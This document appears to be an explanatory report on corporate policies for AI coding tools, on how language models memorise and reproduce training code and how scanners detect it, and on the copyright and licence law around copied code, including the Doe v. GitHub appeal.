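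*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that Anthropic had accused Alibaba in June of extracting Claude's capabilities through more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba also sells a competing tool, and Anthropic already restricts access from China, so the security concern may be sincere, but it also suited Alibaba's interests.

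Goldman Sachs limited access to some AI coding tools by job. State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's report of 2 November, describes October guidance that reserves Claude Code and GitHub's AI tools for engineers and "strats", who combine trading, quantitative research and programming. The guidance followed a review of productivity and risk. Goldman has more than 12,000 developers among roughly 47,000 employees. Traders had used the agents to monitor clients' trading and to model positions, work that the bank's chief information officer had praised as recently as July.

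Goldman has given few details of the risk. State of AI's explanation is that an agent typically has the same access as the person using it, and that an engineer's code normally goes through review and testing before it reaches anything important, while a trader's script may not. Cornelißen (2026), in *Goldman Sachs*, finds the official reasons weak and thinks the problem lies more in rules and training. That criticism is fair, since a trader with training and a review process could be safer than a careless engineer. But a rule based on job title is easier to enforce, which probably matters a lot in a bank with tens of thousands of employees.

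An earlier restriction at Goldman had a clearer legal basis. In April the bank removed its Hong Kong bankers' access to Claude after reading its contract with Anthropic strictly and consulting Anthropic, according to The Standard's *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI source says*. A business plan for an AI tool may not cover all of a company's offices, or developers who travel or work abroad.

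All four companies kept some form of AI or were building their own. A company with 50 developers usually can't build its own, so copying their bans without their alternatives would leave its staff with no AI tools. Even large companies change their minds. Orosz (2026) reported in *The Pulse* that Amazon, which sells its own coding tools, in May allowed its engineers to use Claude Code and Codex.

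### Unapproved use

Developers who lose an approved account under a ban still have the same reasons for wanting one. Reliable figures on how many developers break outright bans are hard to find, partly because those who do have reason to hide it. Vukovic and colleagues reviewed 35 surveys and found that policy frameworks are rarely evaluated systematically, so there is little evidence about which rules people follow.

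A developer who believes that an AI tool saves hours every week will be tempted to use it, whether or not the belief is correct. When Vukovic and colleagues surveyed 57 developers at one technology company in May 2025, 88% felt that AI assistants made them more productive, and 44 of the 57 put the gain at 25% or more. People who answer such a survey probably like the tools more than most developers do, and they may overestimate the benefit. eu-LISA cites an experiment from early 2025 in which AI tools slowed developers down by about 19% on real open-source tasks.

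China provides some indirect evidence that developers will get round a ban on AI coding tools. The Standard reports that Claude Code became popular among programmers there despite Anthropic's restrictions on users and organisations in the country, and that Anthropic was worried enough about unauthorised resellers to mark its prompts. These programmers were getting round a vendor's ban, not necessarily an employer's, but it took them some effort. A developer at the payroll company would need only a phone and a personal account to get round the company's ban.

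Samsung seems to have expected something similar. Its 2023 rules also forbade employees to enter company information into AI tools away from work, where the company could not practically check. At Goldman, according to Cornelißen, the affected teams have no internal replacement for the agents and their work has slowed. State of AI reports that the bank's general assistant remains available, but an assistant that answers questions can't replace an agent that writes and runs a program. A team that has lost its agents has a strong incentive to find another way to use them.

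A ban on AI tools can expose more code than a business subscription would if it drives developers to personal accounts. Their prompts fall under consumer terms, possibly with training on those prompts turned on, and the company has no record of what they sent. This is the best argument for offering at least one approved tool. It doesn't apply to radar software or to code that a client has barred from AI tools, because even a little approved use would be unlawful or a breach of contract. For that code, the company has to rely on technical barriers, such as a separate machine without internet access.

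### What the rules should contain

A policy works best if a developer can read it in five minutes and knows what to do with the file on the screen. The payroll company's version might contain these rules:

- Use only the tools on the approved list, signed in with the account that the company provides. Don't use a personal account on company code, even with training turned off.
- You may use the hosted tool on our own code. Use it on a client's code only if the project page confirms that the client has agreed in writing. Otherwise use the local model, unless the client forbids AI altogether.
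- Never give any AI tool real salary records, passwords or keys.
- Start an agent in the folder of one project, and give it access only to what that project needs.
- Ask the head of security for an exception. You will get an answer within five working days, and every exception has an end date.
- If you send something you shouldn't have, report it the same day. Nobody will punish you for an honest mistake that you report.

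The list of approved tools should name the product, the plan and the permitted features, because a vendor's terms can differ for each. One person has to read the vendors' notices and suspend a tool when its owner, terms or default settings change, or the list will be out of date within months.

Developers need the project page because they can't be expected to know every client agreement. A manager or lawyer should classify each repository once. The company can then enforce much of the rule technically by leaving the hosted tool off machines that hold restricted repositories and blocking unapproved services on the office network. Someone could still use a phone, but blocking prevents accidents, which are probably more common than deliberate breaches.

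Requests for exceptions need a quick answer, because a developer with a deadline on Friday won't wait a month for a committee. Each exception should state the tool, the code, the reason and the end date. The whole policy also needs a regular review, perhaps every six months, since Samsung's "temporary" restriction stayed in place for some time after much better contracts and tools became available.

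After an incident, logs help the company find out which code an agent read and which passwords to replace. A log of the user, tool, version, model, repository and time is enough for most purposes. Storing every prompt as well would help investigators more, but it would also create a second copy of the source code, with any secrets in it, which an intruder could steal or a court could order the company to hand over. The payroll company could keep full prompts for a short period, say 30 days, and the basic record for a year. It should tell employees about both, and in some countries it must consult them or their representatives first.

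Training should use situations from the company's own work, such as a failed test that prints a customer's salary, a freelancer who receives the project as a zip file, and an agent that requests access to a folder outside the project. An hour on these three cases would teach more than a slide about "responsible AI". Developers should also practise what to do after a mistake, including whom to tell and how to replace a key.

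Some months later, the company can check whether the rules work by asking developers anonymously which tools they used in the past month and why they used any unapproved ones. It can then compare the answers with the log. If many developers name the same unapproved tool, the company should find out what that tool does better than the approved one before considering a stricter ban.

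## Checking whether generated code copies existing code

Whichever deployment the payroll company chooses, even one that keeps its code on its own servers, its developers will accept code from a model trained on millions of public files. Some of that code may closely copy one of those files.

### Why models memorise some code

A model learns general patterns from most of its training code, such as closing a file after reading it, but it memorises some passages. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), the model gives a memorised passage an unusually high probability. Researchers usually can't find where a model stores such a passage, so they look for memorisation in its output.

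Repetition is a well-documented cause of memorisation. Programmers copy popular functions into thousands of repositories, and each copy is another training example. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues counted near-identical copies of Python functions in one model's training data. Functions that the model reproduced almost word for word had 4.8 such copies on average, compared with 0.2 for functions it did not reproduce. Model size also matters. A 7-billion-parameter version of the same model memorised up to 50% fewer functions than the 32-billion-parameter version.

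It is also easier to get a model to reproduce distinctive text, because an odd name or number leaves few plausible continuations. The best-known case is a function that quickly approximates one divided by a square root, using the strange constant 0x5f3759df. It comes from the video game Quake III, whose source code is under the GPL. In 2021 the programmer Armin Ronacher got Copilot to reproduce the whole function, including the comments, as Hanmongkolchai (2025) recounts in *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique*.

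The prompt also affects how much code a model copies. *CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT reproduced more copyleft code when given more context, and less at a higher temperature, a setting that makes output more random. A developer who pastes the first half of a GPL function and asks for the rest is therefore taking a greater risk than one who describes an overtime rule in their own words.

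### Why a match does not prove copying

Programmers working independently often write the same code for a simple task, such as a loop that adds up a list of hours. The rules of a programming language also force many choices. In Python, a block that begins with `try` must continue with `except` or `finally`, so seeing either word in the output is no evidence that the model is reproducing a particular file. *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs* (2025) therefore excludes such forced tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from its test for whether a file was in the training data.

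*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes a more general safeguard: researchers should measure the probability the model assigns to similar text it did not train on, and count a passage as extracted only if its probability is clearly higher. Otherwise they may mistake predictable text for memorized text. In the extreme case, a model asked to repeat a passage from the prompt will do so even if it never trained on that passage.

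Meeus and colleagues compared a model trained on a set of Python functions with an earlier version that had not been trained on them. The trained model reproduced 1.6% of the functions nearly verbatim, but the earlier version already reproduced 1.2%. On Rust code, the earlier version reproduced 4.3%. Some of the functions it reproduced were probably easy to predict, and others may have appeared in its training data in another form.

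Developers rarely have an earlier version of the model to compare against, so they usually have to judge from the match itself. Five matching lines of conventional code are weak evidence of copying, but the evidence is strong if forty lines match and include the same odd constant and the same spelling mistake in a comment.

### How often models reproduce code

An early and widely quoted rate of copying came from GitHub (2021). In *GitHub Copilot research recitation*, Ziegler examined 453,780 Python suggestions from nearly 300 GitHub employees' daily use of Copilot. After removing near-duplicates of suggestions that the user had already accepted, Ziegler had 185 possible cases. Of these, 144 were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or common solutions to simple tasks. The other 41 (0.009% of suggestions, or about one per user every ten weeks) looked like real recitation.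 GitHub publicly gave a more cautious figure of at most 0.1%.

*LiCoEval* (Xu, 2024) found a much higher rate. It tested 14 models and found that between 0.88% and 2.01% of their output was so similar to existing open-source code that independent creation was implausible. Most of the models also failed to give accurate licence information, especially for copyleft code. The two studies' rates differ by a factor of 100 or more, in large part because the benchmark requests functions that already exist in open-source projects, while GitHub's employees mostly needed code for their own projects.

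Both studies tested models that are now obsolete. In June 2026, Meeus and colleagues published measurements of four open models, the most recent being OLMo-3. They took functions of 10 to 50 lines, written in five programming languages, from the models' training data and kept those with meaningful logic, such as business rules. They gave each model a function's opening line and some of the code before that line, then had it write the rest of the function. They counted a function as memorised only if the trained model reproduced it but an earlier version or closely related model without that training did not. By this measure, the models memorised 0.3% to 1.0% of the functions nearly verbatim.

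The researchers then looked for functions that a model had reproduced with different code. A coding agent ran the original and generated functions on the same inputs, normally ten, and compared the results. A generated function counted as functionally memorised if at least 80% of the results matched but the text was dissimilar. These functions added another 0.3% to 3.4%. In one example, the original contained fixed values for particular cities, and the model reproduced the logic with a completely different structure. A text comparison missed 92% of the functions that the agent flagged for the largest model.

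Reproducing logic is less of a copyright problem than reproducing text, because copyright doesn't protect what a program does. The greater worry is trade secrets. If a vendor trained on the payroll company's union agreements, a later model might give a competitor the same pay rules under different variable names, and a search for copied text wouldn't find them.

Some of the measured effect may have arisen because the later models had also trained on other code and become better at programming. The prompts also came from the training data, which made reproduction more likely than in ordinary work. But the models were smaller than the best commercial ones, and larger models tend to memorise more. Outsiders can't repeat the test on Claude or GPT because the vendors don't publish their training data.

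### From a match rate to matches per year

GitHub's figures are old, but they come from people doing their normal jobs, so they are the best starting point for estimating what a developer using completion might see:

- One match per 11,068 suggestions (453,780 ÷ 41).
- One match per ten weeks of use, so about 1,107 suggestions a week.
- 44 working weeks a year: 44 ÷ 10 = 4.4 matches shown to each developer.
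- If the developer accepts 30% of suggestions, matches included: 1.3 accepted matches a year.
- For the payroll company's 50 developers: 220 shown and 66 accepted.

The acceptance rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on the match rate. At a match rate of 0.1%, each developer would see about 49 matches a year and accept about 15. Using LiCoEval's rate, which would give hundreds, would be a mistake because developers don't constantly ask for well-known open-source functions.

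Matches are also unevenly spread. Ziegler found that they commonly appeared in generic contexts or near the start of a file, when the model had little of the developer's own code as input. A developer who starts a new project every week will therefore see more matches than average, while one who maintains a single old program may go years without any.

### Agents that write whole files

A copying rate measured per suggestion doesn't carry over to an agent, because a suggestion is usually a few lines and an agent's file may have hundreds. Suppose each function an agent writes has a 0.5% chance of closely copying an existing one. If the chances are independent, a task with 40 functions has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.995⁴⁰) of containing at least one copy. These figures only illustrate the effect of length. Nobody appears to have published a comparable rate for agents in everyday work.

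Agents often start with empty files, which is when Copilot was most likely to reproduce existing code. They can also copy code they haven't memorised, by opening a library on the developer's machine or finding a solution on the web and then reproducing it from their context.

In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) studied the extreme case, in which an agent rewrites a whole project with access to the original code. A dispute in March 2026 made this a practical question. The maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects a text file's character encoding, used an agent to rewrite it and changed its licence from the copyleft LGPL to MIT. The original author objected. The maintainer replied that JPlag, a plagiarism detector for source code, had found at most 1.29% similarity with the previous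 version.

The researchers had agents rewrite six copyleft projects from scratch, 54 times in all. The result scored below 25% on JPlag in 42 runs and below 5% in six, although the agent had access to the original code throughout. Programs rewritten from different projects scored as high as 10.5% against each other, so a score of 1.29% is consistent with unrelated code, but also with some rewrites.

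The scores also varied between runs. Three runs of the same agent on the same project, with the same prompt, scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. For each of the 18 combinations of project and agent, at least one of three runs scored under 25%. Somebody who wanted a low score could therefore run the agent three times and publish the lowest-scoring result.

Shared details turned out to be poor evidence of copying. One of the researchers wrote a new version of each project without copying from the original. These versions contained 49.7% of the original's distinctive details, such as libraries, names and constants, compared with 44.5% for the agents' rewrites. Independently written programs can share such details because they do the same job. For example, any program that swaps faces in a video needs much the same libraries. The study had only one independent version per project, all written by the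 same person, so it can't rule out that a better measure exists.

Only the record of the session showed that the agent had the original. A company that wants to claim its code was written independently should therefore keep the prompts, the logs and a copy of the folder the agent worked in. The payroll company, which deletes full prompts after 30 days, would need to make an exception for such a project.

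### Duplicate-detection filters and code referencing

A duplicate-detection filter checks a suggestion before the developer sees it. Copilot's filter hides suggestions that match public code. According to GitHub's documentation in 2025, it compared a passage of about 150 characters, including some of the surrounding code, with an index of public code on GitHub. The filter can therefore miss copies that are only a line or two long, and copies of code that exists only on another site or was published after GitHub last updated the index.

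Changing the names in copied code can hide it from a search for exact text. If a model copies a function but changes `hours_worked` to `hrs` throughout, each new name breaks up the matching text, and the remaining pieces may all be too short to trigger the filter. A filter that also catches near matches is harder to evade, but *DevLicOps* cites research in which such filters were still easy to circumvent, and warns that they may make suggestions more generic.

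The payroll company should turn the filter on anyway, since it has almost no downside and removes the most obvious copies. It should also check whether the setting covers chat and agents as well as completion. The filter is more of a nuisance for open-source maintainers because, as Hanmongkolchai points out, they have legitimate reasons to reproduce public code, including their own.

Code referencing shows the match instead of hiding it. The developer gets links to repositories that contain the matching code, with their licences where the tool can identify them, and decides what to do. Code referencing can miss the same copies as a filter because both rely on the same kind of search.

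Asking a chatbot where its code came from is not a reliable way to check for copying. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which up to 48% of the links Gemini gave were unrelated to the code.

### Snippet scanners

A snippet scanner checks code that is already in the project or about to enter it. *DevLicOps* recommends running one whenever a developer pushes code to the shared repository. The scanner can then check everything, including code somebody pasted from an unapproved tool. The proposal names SCANOSS, FOSSA and Black Duck, which can report the licence, the affected lines and the percentage copied.

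Many detectors compare fingerprints instead of whole texts. Winnowing, a widely used method, works like this, with the settings that Gurioli and colleagues chose:

1. Remove comments, spaces and other inessential characters.
2. Cut the rest into overlapping pieces of five characters.
3. Turn each piece into a number with a fixed formula.
4. Look at every four consecutive numbers and keep the smallest.
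5. Compare the numbers that remain with those of known files.

If two files share a passage of at least eight characters (5 + 4 − 1), they have at least one fingerprint in common. The detector ignores very common fingerprints and ranks files by how many of the others they share. Renaming a variable changes only the pieces that contain it, so a partly renamed copy still shares many fingerprints with its source.

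*DevLicOps* gives no accuracy figures for the three products but advises using more than one. Before buying a scanner, a company can test it by taking ten functions from GPL projects, renaming the variables in some, shortening others, adding them all to a repository and counting how many the scanner reports. The company could also add ten functions of its own that no public project contains. Any of these that the scanner reports are false alarms.

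### Provenance tools

CodeGenLink, an extension for Copilot, searches the web for the likely origin of generated code. It uses a model with web search to find related pages, extracts the code from them and compares it with the generated code. It then displays the pages whose code exceeds a similarity threshold, with a possible licence.

Bifolco and colleagues tested the tool on 201 programming tasks in Java and Python. With the strictest setting for detecting copied blocks, every link it displayed was relevant. With a looser setting based on similar wording, as few as 58% were. But the researchers judged only 43 of the 541 links produced by the web search highly relevant. The tool found a licence for about 44% of all links, and 93% of those licences were right. Many of the remaining links led to blogs and tutorials that state no licence for their code.

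The CodeGenLink evaluation did not measure how many true sources the tool missed, because nobody has a list of the true sources of generated code. An empty result is therefore very weak evidence that the code was not copied. The tool also sends the code to an outside model (OpenAI's, in the version tested), so a company would need to approve it like any other hosted tool.

HST, which Gurioli and colleagues built, searches a model's training data instead of the web. It turns a fragment of code into an embedding, finds the 100 files with the most similar embeddings and ranks them by comparing Winnowing fingerprints. The embedding search is necessary because comparing the fragment's fingerprints with those of billions of files, one by one, would take too long.

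The main test used fragments cut from 100,000 known snippets, with some of the variables renamed in about half of them. Each search earns 1 if the true source comes first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on. The table gives the average of these scores, called the mean reciprocal rank, as a percentage, alongside the result for OLMoTrace, an existing tool that looks for exact passages.

| Length of the fragment | Winnowing alone | HST | OLMoTrace |
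|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens (1–2 lines) | 20.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 |
| 30 tokens (about 4 lines) | 68.3 | 68.9 | 39.2 |
| 60 tokens (about 6 lines) | 84.2 | 89.6 | 44.3 |
| 120 tokens (about 11 lines) | 91.3 | 95.4 | 53.4 |
| 480 tokens (about 31 lines) | 97.8 | 99.3 | 67.3 |

None of the methods is reliable on fragments shorter than about four lines. On longer fragments, renaming makes OLMoTrace perform much worse because it splits the exact passages that the tool relies on. The comparison may be slightly biased toward HST, since OLMoTrace appears to have been given only fragments from the renaming procedure.

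HST would probably score lower in practice. Every fragment in the test had a true source, but much generated code has none, and HST will still return a list of similar files for it. The researchers also changed only names, while real output often contains added, deleted and reordered statements.

The biggest obstacle is lack of access to training data. HST needs the model's training data, so it can't check output from the leading commercial models. Some open-source projects ban generated code partly because nobody can trace where it came from. The EU's AI Act requires vendors to publish a summary of their training data, but a summary can't be used to check whether a particular function was copied.

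### What to do with a match

Suppose a scanner reports that 40 lines of the payroll company's new overtime function match a public project. Someone first has to compare the two and decide whether the shared part is distinctive. If it is standard code for opening a database, a short note is enough. If it includes the same unusual structure and comments, the company should treat it as a copy.

The next step is to identify the licence, preferably from the earliest known source. The developers of the repository in the scanner's report may have copied the function from elsewhere and put the wrong licence on it. Code from Stack Overflow generally has a Creative Commons licence with its own share-alike condition. If the code has no licence, the company has no permission to use it.

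The company can then choose among three remedies:

- **Comply.** For MIT-licensed code, adding the missing notice and licence text is usually enough. The GPL's terms may be acceptable for a minor helper program but hardly for the payroll system.
- **Rewrite.** *DevLicOps* cautions that changing a few lines to satisfy the scanner is unlikely to be sufficient. It is safer for one person to describe what the function must do and another, who hasn't seen the match, to write it. Asking the same model to "make it different" would probably produce a lower similarity score without making the code independent.
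- **Remove.** If the feature isn't essential, or an established library does the same job under a suitable licence, deleting the code is quickest.

Whoever handles the match should record the source, the licence and the remedy, so that nobody has to resolve the same match again after the next scan. If the product has already shipped, the company should consult a lawyer about past distribution, since replacing the code corrects only future versions. The company should also read the vendor's indemnity before editing the generated code, because changes can void the indemnity.

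### Training on permissively licensed code

All these checks come after the model has produced the code. Some developers of open models have tried to prevent the problem by choosing the training data more carefully.

The Stack, a large public collection of source code from the BigCode research project, is the main example. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that one version kept 6.4 terabytes of permissively licensed code out of 102 terabytes. Hanmongkolchai notes that the second edition is less strict because it also includes code without an explicit licence. Programmers can look up their code with a tool called "Am I in The Stack" and ask for its removal. But removal takes time and doesn't affect older versions of the collection or models already trained on it. It is also up to programmers to request removal, and they may never have heard of The Stack.

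Wrong licence labels are harder to deal with. If someone copies a GPL file into an MIT-licensed repository, anyone who builds a dataset using repository licences will treat the file as MIT code. People call this licence laundering. *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2024) compared training datasets with a collection of strongly copyleft code and found licence inconsistencies in every dataset examined. About 38 million of 514 million files (7%) were exact duplicates of files in that collection. That share is too large to dismiss, although some of those files may have been permissively licensed originals, since an exact match doesn't show which copy came first.

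Even when the labels are correct, users must still give the attribution that permissive licences require. A model trained only on public-domain code would free its users from this requirement, but Hanmongkolchai looked for one of reasonable quality in 2025 and found none.

Models trained on carefully chosen data have also been much weaker. Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, was trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, including the permissive part of The Stack v2. In Hanmongkolchai's test on 105 Python editing tasks with detailed instructions, Comma succeeded in 9% of attempts, compared with 58% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time.

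Hanmongkolchai tried to close this gap with a "Chinese wall", a technique from reverse engineering. Traditionally, one team studies a competitor's program and writes a specification. A second team, which has never seen the program, then writes a new program from the specification. In the experiment, Gemini read each task and added instructions to the code as comments. A second model then received the commented code and made the changes.

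| Second model | Success alone | Success with Gemini's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | 9% | 21% |
| StarCoder2 | 35% | 42% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 69% |

The comments more than doubled Comma's success rate, but it still failed nearly 80% of the time. Phi-4 with comments did better than Gemini alone, but that is of little help here because Microsoft has not disclosed Phi-4's training data.

The separation between the two models is also weaker than in the original technique. Gemini may have memorised licensed code, and a sufficiently detailed comment could pass that code's structure to the second model. The second model was also trained on millions of files from existing programs. Hanmongkolchai doesn't claim that the result would satisfy a court. The payroll company would also have to send its code to Gemini, so the method doesn't help with code that must stay in-house.

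## Judging the legal risk of using copied code

Suppose the payroll company had no scanner and sold its product with 40 copied lines in the overtime function. The owner of those lines could sue the company even if the vendor had trained its model lawfully, because the vendor and the company copied the code separately and each is responsible for its own copying.

### The vendor's copying and the user's

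A vendor copies public code when it collects training data and trains a model on it. Most AI copyright lawsuits are about whether this is lawful. A developer who accepts a suggestion that reproduces protected code also copies it, and the developer's company copies it again whenever it distributes the program.

A company that uses AI coding tools has more to fear from one long, distinctive passage that matches someone else's code than from its vendor losing a court case over training. If a court found the training unlawful, the owners of the training code would have a claim against the vendor, but to sue a user they would still need to show that the user's program copies their code. A ruling that the training was lawful would not give users permission to publish a copy of somebody's function.

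AI vendors have a reason to blame users for copied output. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and in September 2026 the company argued that users, not Anthropic, perform the act that produces a copied lyric, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The court had not yet ruled on the argument. If it succeeds and other courts extend it to code, copyright owners will have more reason to sue whoever wrote the prompt.

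### What the owner has to prove

To win a copyright infringement case in the United States, the plaintiff has to prove that they own a valid copyright, that the defendant actually copied the work, and that the protected parts of the two works are substantially similar.

An owner can rarely prove copying directly, so courts accept evidence that the defendant had access to the original and wrote something similar, or that the two works are too alike for coincidence. In a case summarized in Justia's *Copyright Opinion Summaries*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, upheld the dismissal of a claim over fictional characters because the claimant had plausibly alleged neither. Debevoise's *Copyright's Big Year* (2026) notes that the court has also become stricter about what a claimant must allege about access.

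AI tools complicate the question of access because the model may have trained on the original function even if the payroll company's developer never saw it. The function's owner would argue that the developer had access through the model. No court appears to have decided whether that is enough to establish access to code, but the argument looks reasonable for a popular public repository and weak for a private one. Access is easiest to prove when an agent opened the original on the developer's machine and the session log recorded it.

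Courts test for similarity in different ways. The Ninth Circuit uses an "extrinsic" test, which compares protectable elements objectively, and an "intrinsic" test of whether an ordinary observer would find the works similar in overall feel. Many other federal courts first filter out what copyright doesn't protect, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case* reports that a photographer in a dispute over a tattoo urged a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges to drop the intrinsic test.

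For software, many courts use a method with three stages, called abstraction, filtration and comparison. Applied to the overtime function, it would work roughly like this:

1. Describe the function at several levels, from its purpose (calculating overtime pay) down to the individual lines.
2. Take out everything copyright doesn't protect, such as the legal overtime rate, the file format that the tax office requires, and any step that efficiency dictates.
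3. Compare what remains, perhaps an unusual way of organising twelve exceptions, with the same parts of the other program.

If only the pay rule and a standard loop match, filtering leaves nothing to compare and the claim fails. Forty lines that share an odd structure, names and comments would probably remain.

### Why ignorance of the source is no defence

A US copyright owner doesn't have to prove that the defendant knew about the copying. In 1976 a New York court found George Harrison liable because "My Sweet Lord" copied the melody of an earlier song, although it accepted that he had copied it subconsciously. A developer who accepts a function that a model has memorised from its training data is in a similar position, but has less of an excuse if a filter for matching code was available and switched off.

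Independent creation is a complete defence, so a developer who wrote the same code without copying it has not infringed copyright. But if the model reproduced the owner's code, the result is not an independent creation, even if the developer acted in good faith.

Good faith matters more when a court decides how much the defendant must pay. The court can lower the award if the defendant had no reason to suspect infringement, but normally not if the defendant had access to published copies with a copyright notice. If the company sees a scanner's report and keeps selling the product without investigating, the copyright owner can argue that the infringement is now wilful. In Germany and the United Kingdom, too, a court can order an unwitting infringer to stop, but ignorance may reduce or exclude damages.

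A user can also plead fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that Google could reuse about 11,500 lines of Java code because they formed an interface that programmers already knew and Google used them on a new kind of platform. The payroll company would struggle to make the same argument for a function it copied into a commercial product to do the same job it did in the original code.

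### What an infringement could cost

An owner can claim either actual losses plus the infringer's profits from the copying, or statutory damages, which are amounts fixed by law:

- normally $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed
- up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful
- as little as $200 if the defendant had no reason to know.

These amounts apply per work, so selling 1,000 copies of the payroll program doesn't multiply them by 1,000. Owners can claim them, and recover their lawyers' fees, only if they registered the copyright before the infringement began or within three months of first publishing the work. Many open-source programmers never register their work, although American authors must do so before they can sue.

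Without early registration, the award may be small. Suppose the payroll program has earned $2 million a year in profit for three years, and a court attributes 0.1% of that profit to the copied lines. The owner would receive $6,000 (3 × $2,000,000 × 0.001), plus any lost licence fees, which are hard to prove for code that the owner gives away. The company could easily spend more than that on its own lawyers in the first month. The larger commercial danger is an injunction, a court order to stop selling the program until the company has replaced the copied code.

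### What breaking an open-source licence leads to

In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court confirmed that authors can enforce the conditions of an open-source licence through copyright, even when they charge nothing. A company that ships code without meeting those conditions can therefore infringe copyright, just as if it had no licence.

Most authors of MIT-licensed code will probably be satisfied if the company adds the missing notice and apologises. An author could still claim for past copies, but has lost little money.

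Breaching the GPL has more serious consequences because the company has to change its product or its business. It can either release the source code of the work derived from GPL code or stop distributing that work until it has removed the copied part. The company can choose because an owner can't normally use copyright law to make it publish its source code. Under version 3 of the GPL, a first-time offender regains its rights under the license if it fixes the problem within 30 days of the owner's notice. Version 2 ends those rights automatically and has no grace period.

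Some courts have awarded large sums. In 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay more than €500,000 for using a GPL-licensed library in breach of its licence. But Orange had built the whole library into a system for the French government, and the dispute had lasted more than a decade. A company that accidentally includes one function and replaces it after a complaint is in a much better legal position.

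Copyleft applies to works derived from GPL code, and copying a trivial or unprotectable line doesn't create one, though developers sometimes fear that a single copied line will turn the entire product into GPL code. In a dispute between Oracle and the support company Rimini Street, the Ninth Circuit held that software that only interoperates with another program is not a derivative work without "something more", according to the law firm Fenwick's *Interoperable or Infringing*. The copyright lawyer Jonathan Band notes that the judges relied on a treatise that says a derivative work must have substantially copied an earlier one. So if an agent writes a tool that exchanges data with a GPL program but copies none of its code, the GPL probably doesn't cover the tool, but it may if the agent copies a substantial function.

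### Doe v. GitHub, from the complaint to the appeal

The main lawsuit over AI-generated code deals with the vendors' conduct. In November 2022, two anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that the companies had violated the programmers' rights by training Copilot and OpenAI's Codex on their code, according to *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Morgan, 2024). More programmers joined later, and the plaintiffs hoped to represent everyone in the same position.

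They sued mainly under their licences and section 1202(b) of US copyright law, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), rather than for ordinary copyright infringement. Section 1202(b)(1) forbids intentionally removing or altering copyright management information, such as an author's name or licence terms, without permission. Section 1202(b)(3) forbids distributing works knowing that someone has removed this information. In both cases, the person must also know, or have reason to know, that doing so will help or conceal an infringement.

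Section 1202 was attractive because it requires no registration and carries damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation. The complaint contained this estimate:

- 1.2 million Copilot users × 3 violations each = 3.6 million violations.
- 3.6 million × $2,500 = $9 billion.

The programmers reached three violations per user by counting one piece of copied output three times, once each for the missing attribution, copyright notice and licence terms. No court accepted the total, but its size explains why both sides put so much effort into what looks like a dispute over missing notices.

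Judge Jon Tigar of the federal court for the Northern District of California narrowed the case in stages. According to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, in May 2023 he dismissed most of the claims that were not based on section 1202(b) or the licences, including fraud and false designation of origin. He also found that the programmers could not seek damages, because none had shown that Copilot had reproduced their code. They responded with examples of Copilot output that matched code three of them had written, at least some of which was under the MIT licence.

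The programmers' own description of Copilot weakened their claim under section 1202(b). They had alleged that its output was often a verbatim copy but that "even more often it is a modification", a passage quoted in the Northern District of California's *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024). Judge Tigar read section 1202(b) as covering only identical copies. In June 2024 he dismissed the claim for good because the programmers had not plausibly alleged any identical copies, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024). He also rejected their requests for unjust enrichment and punitive damages but let their claim for breach of open-source licences continue, as National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* reports.

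Judge Tigar allowed the programmers to appeal before the rest of the case was over. They asked the Ninth Circuit to decide whether section 1202(b)(1) and (b)(3) impose what ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github* calls an "identicality" requirement.

### What the Ninth Circuit decided

Three judges heard the appeal in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* in February 2026 and ruled against the programmers on 16 September. Miller (2026) wrote the court's opinion.

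The court held that the programmers had standing to bring the claim because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. To have standing in federal court, a person must have suffered, or face, a real injury. The defendants had argued that the programmers faced none.

The plaintiffs then lost the claim itself. Under their "output" theory, they argued that Copilot violated section 1202(b) whenever it reproduced code from its training data without the author's name, notice and licence. The court held that this isn't removal. Deleting the author's name from the top of a file removes it from an existing copy, but when Copilot generates the same function token by token, it creates a new text that never had the name, so there is nothing to remove.

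That result fits the words "remove or alter" better than the programmers' reading does, though it is uncomfortable for the author, who goes uncredited either way. The programmers' reading would come close to a general duty to credit anyone whose work the output resembles.

The programmers also argued that the companies stripped the notices from the code while preparing it for training (the "input" theory). The court refused to consider this argument because the programmers had not properly raised it in time, a point that Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* stresses. The Ninth Circuit therefore has not decided whether stripping notices before training violates section 1202(b).

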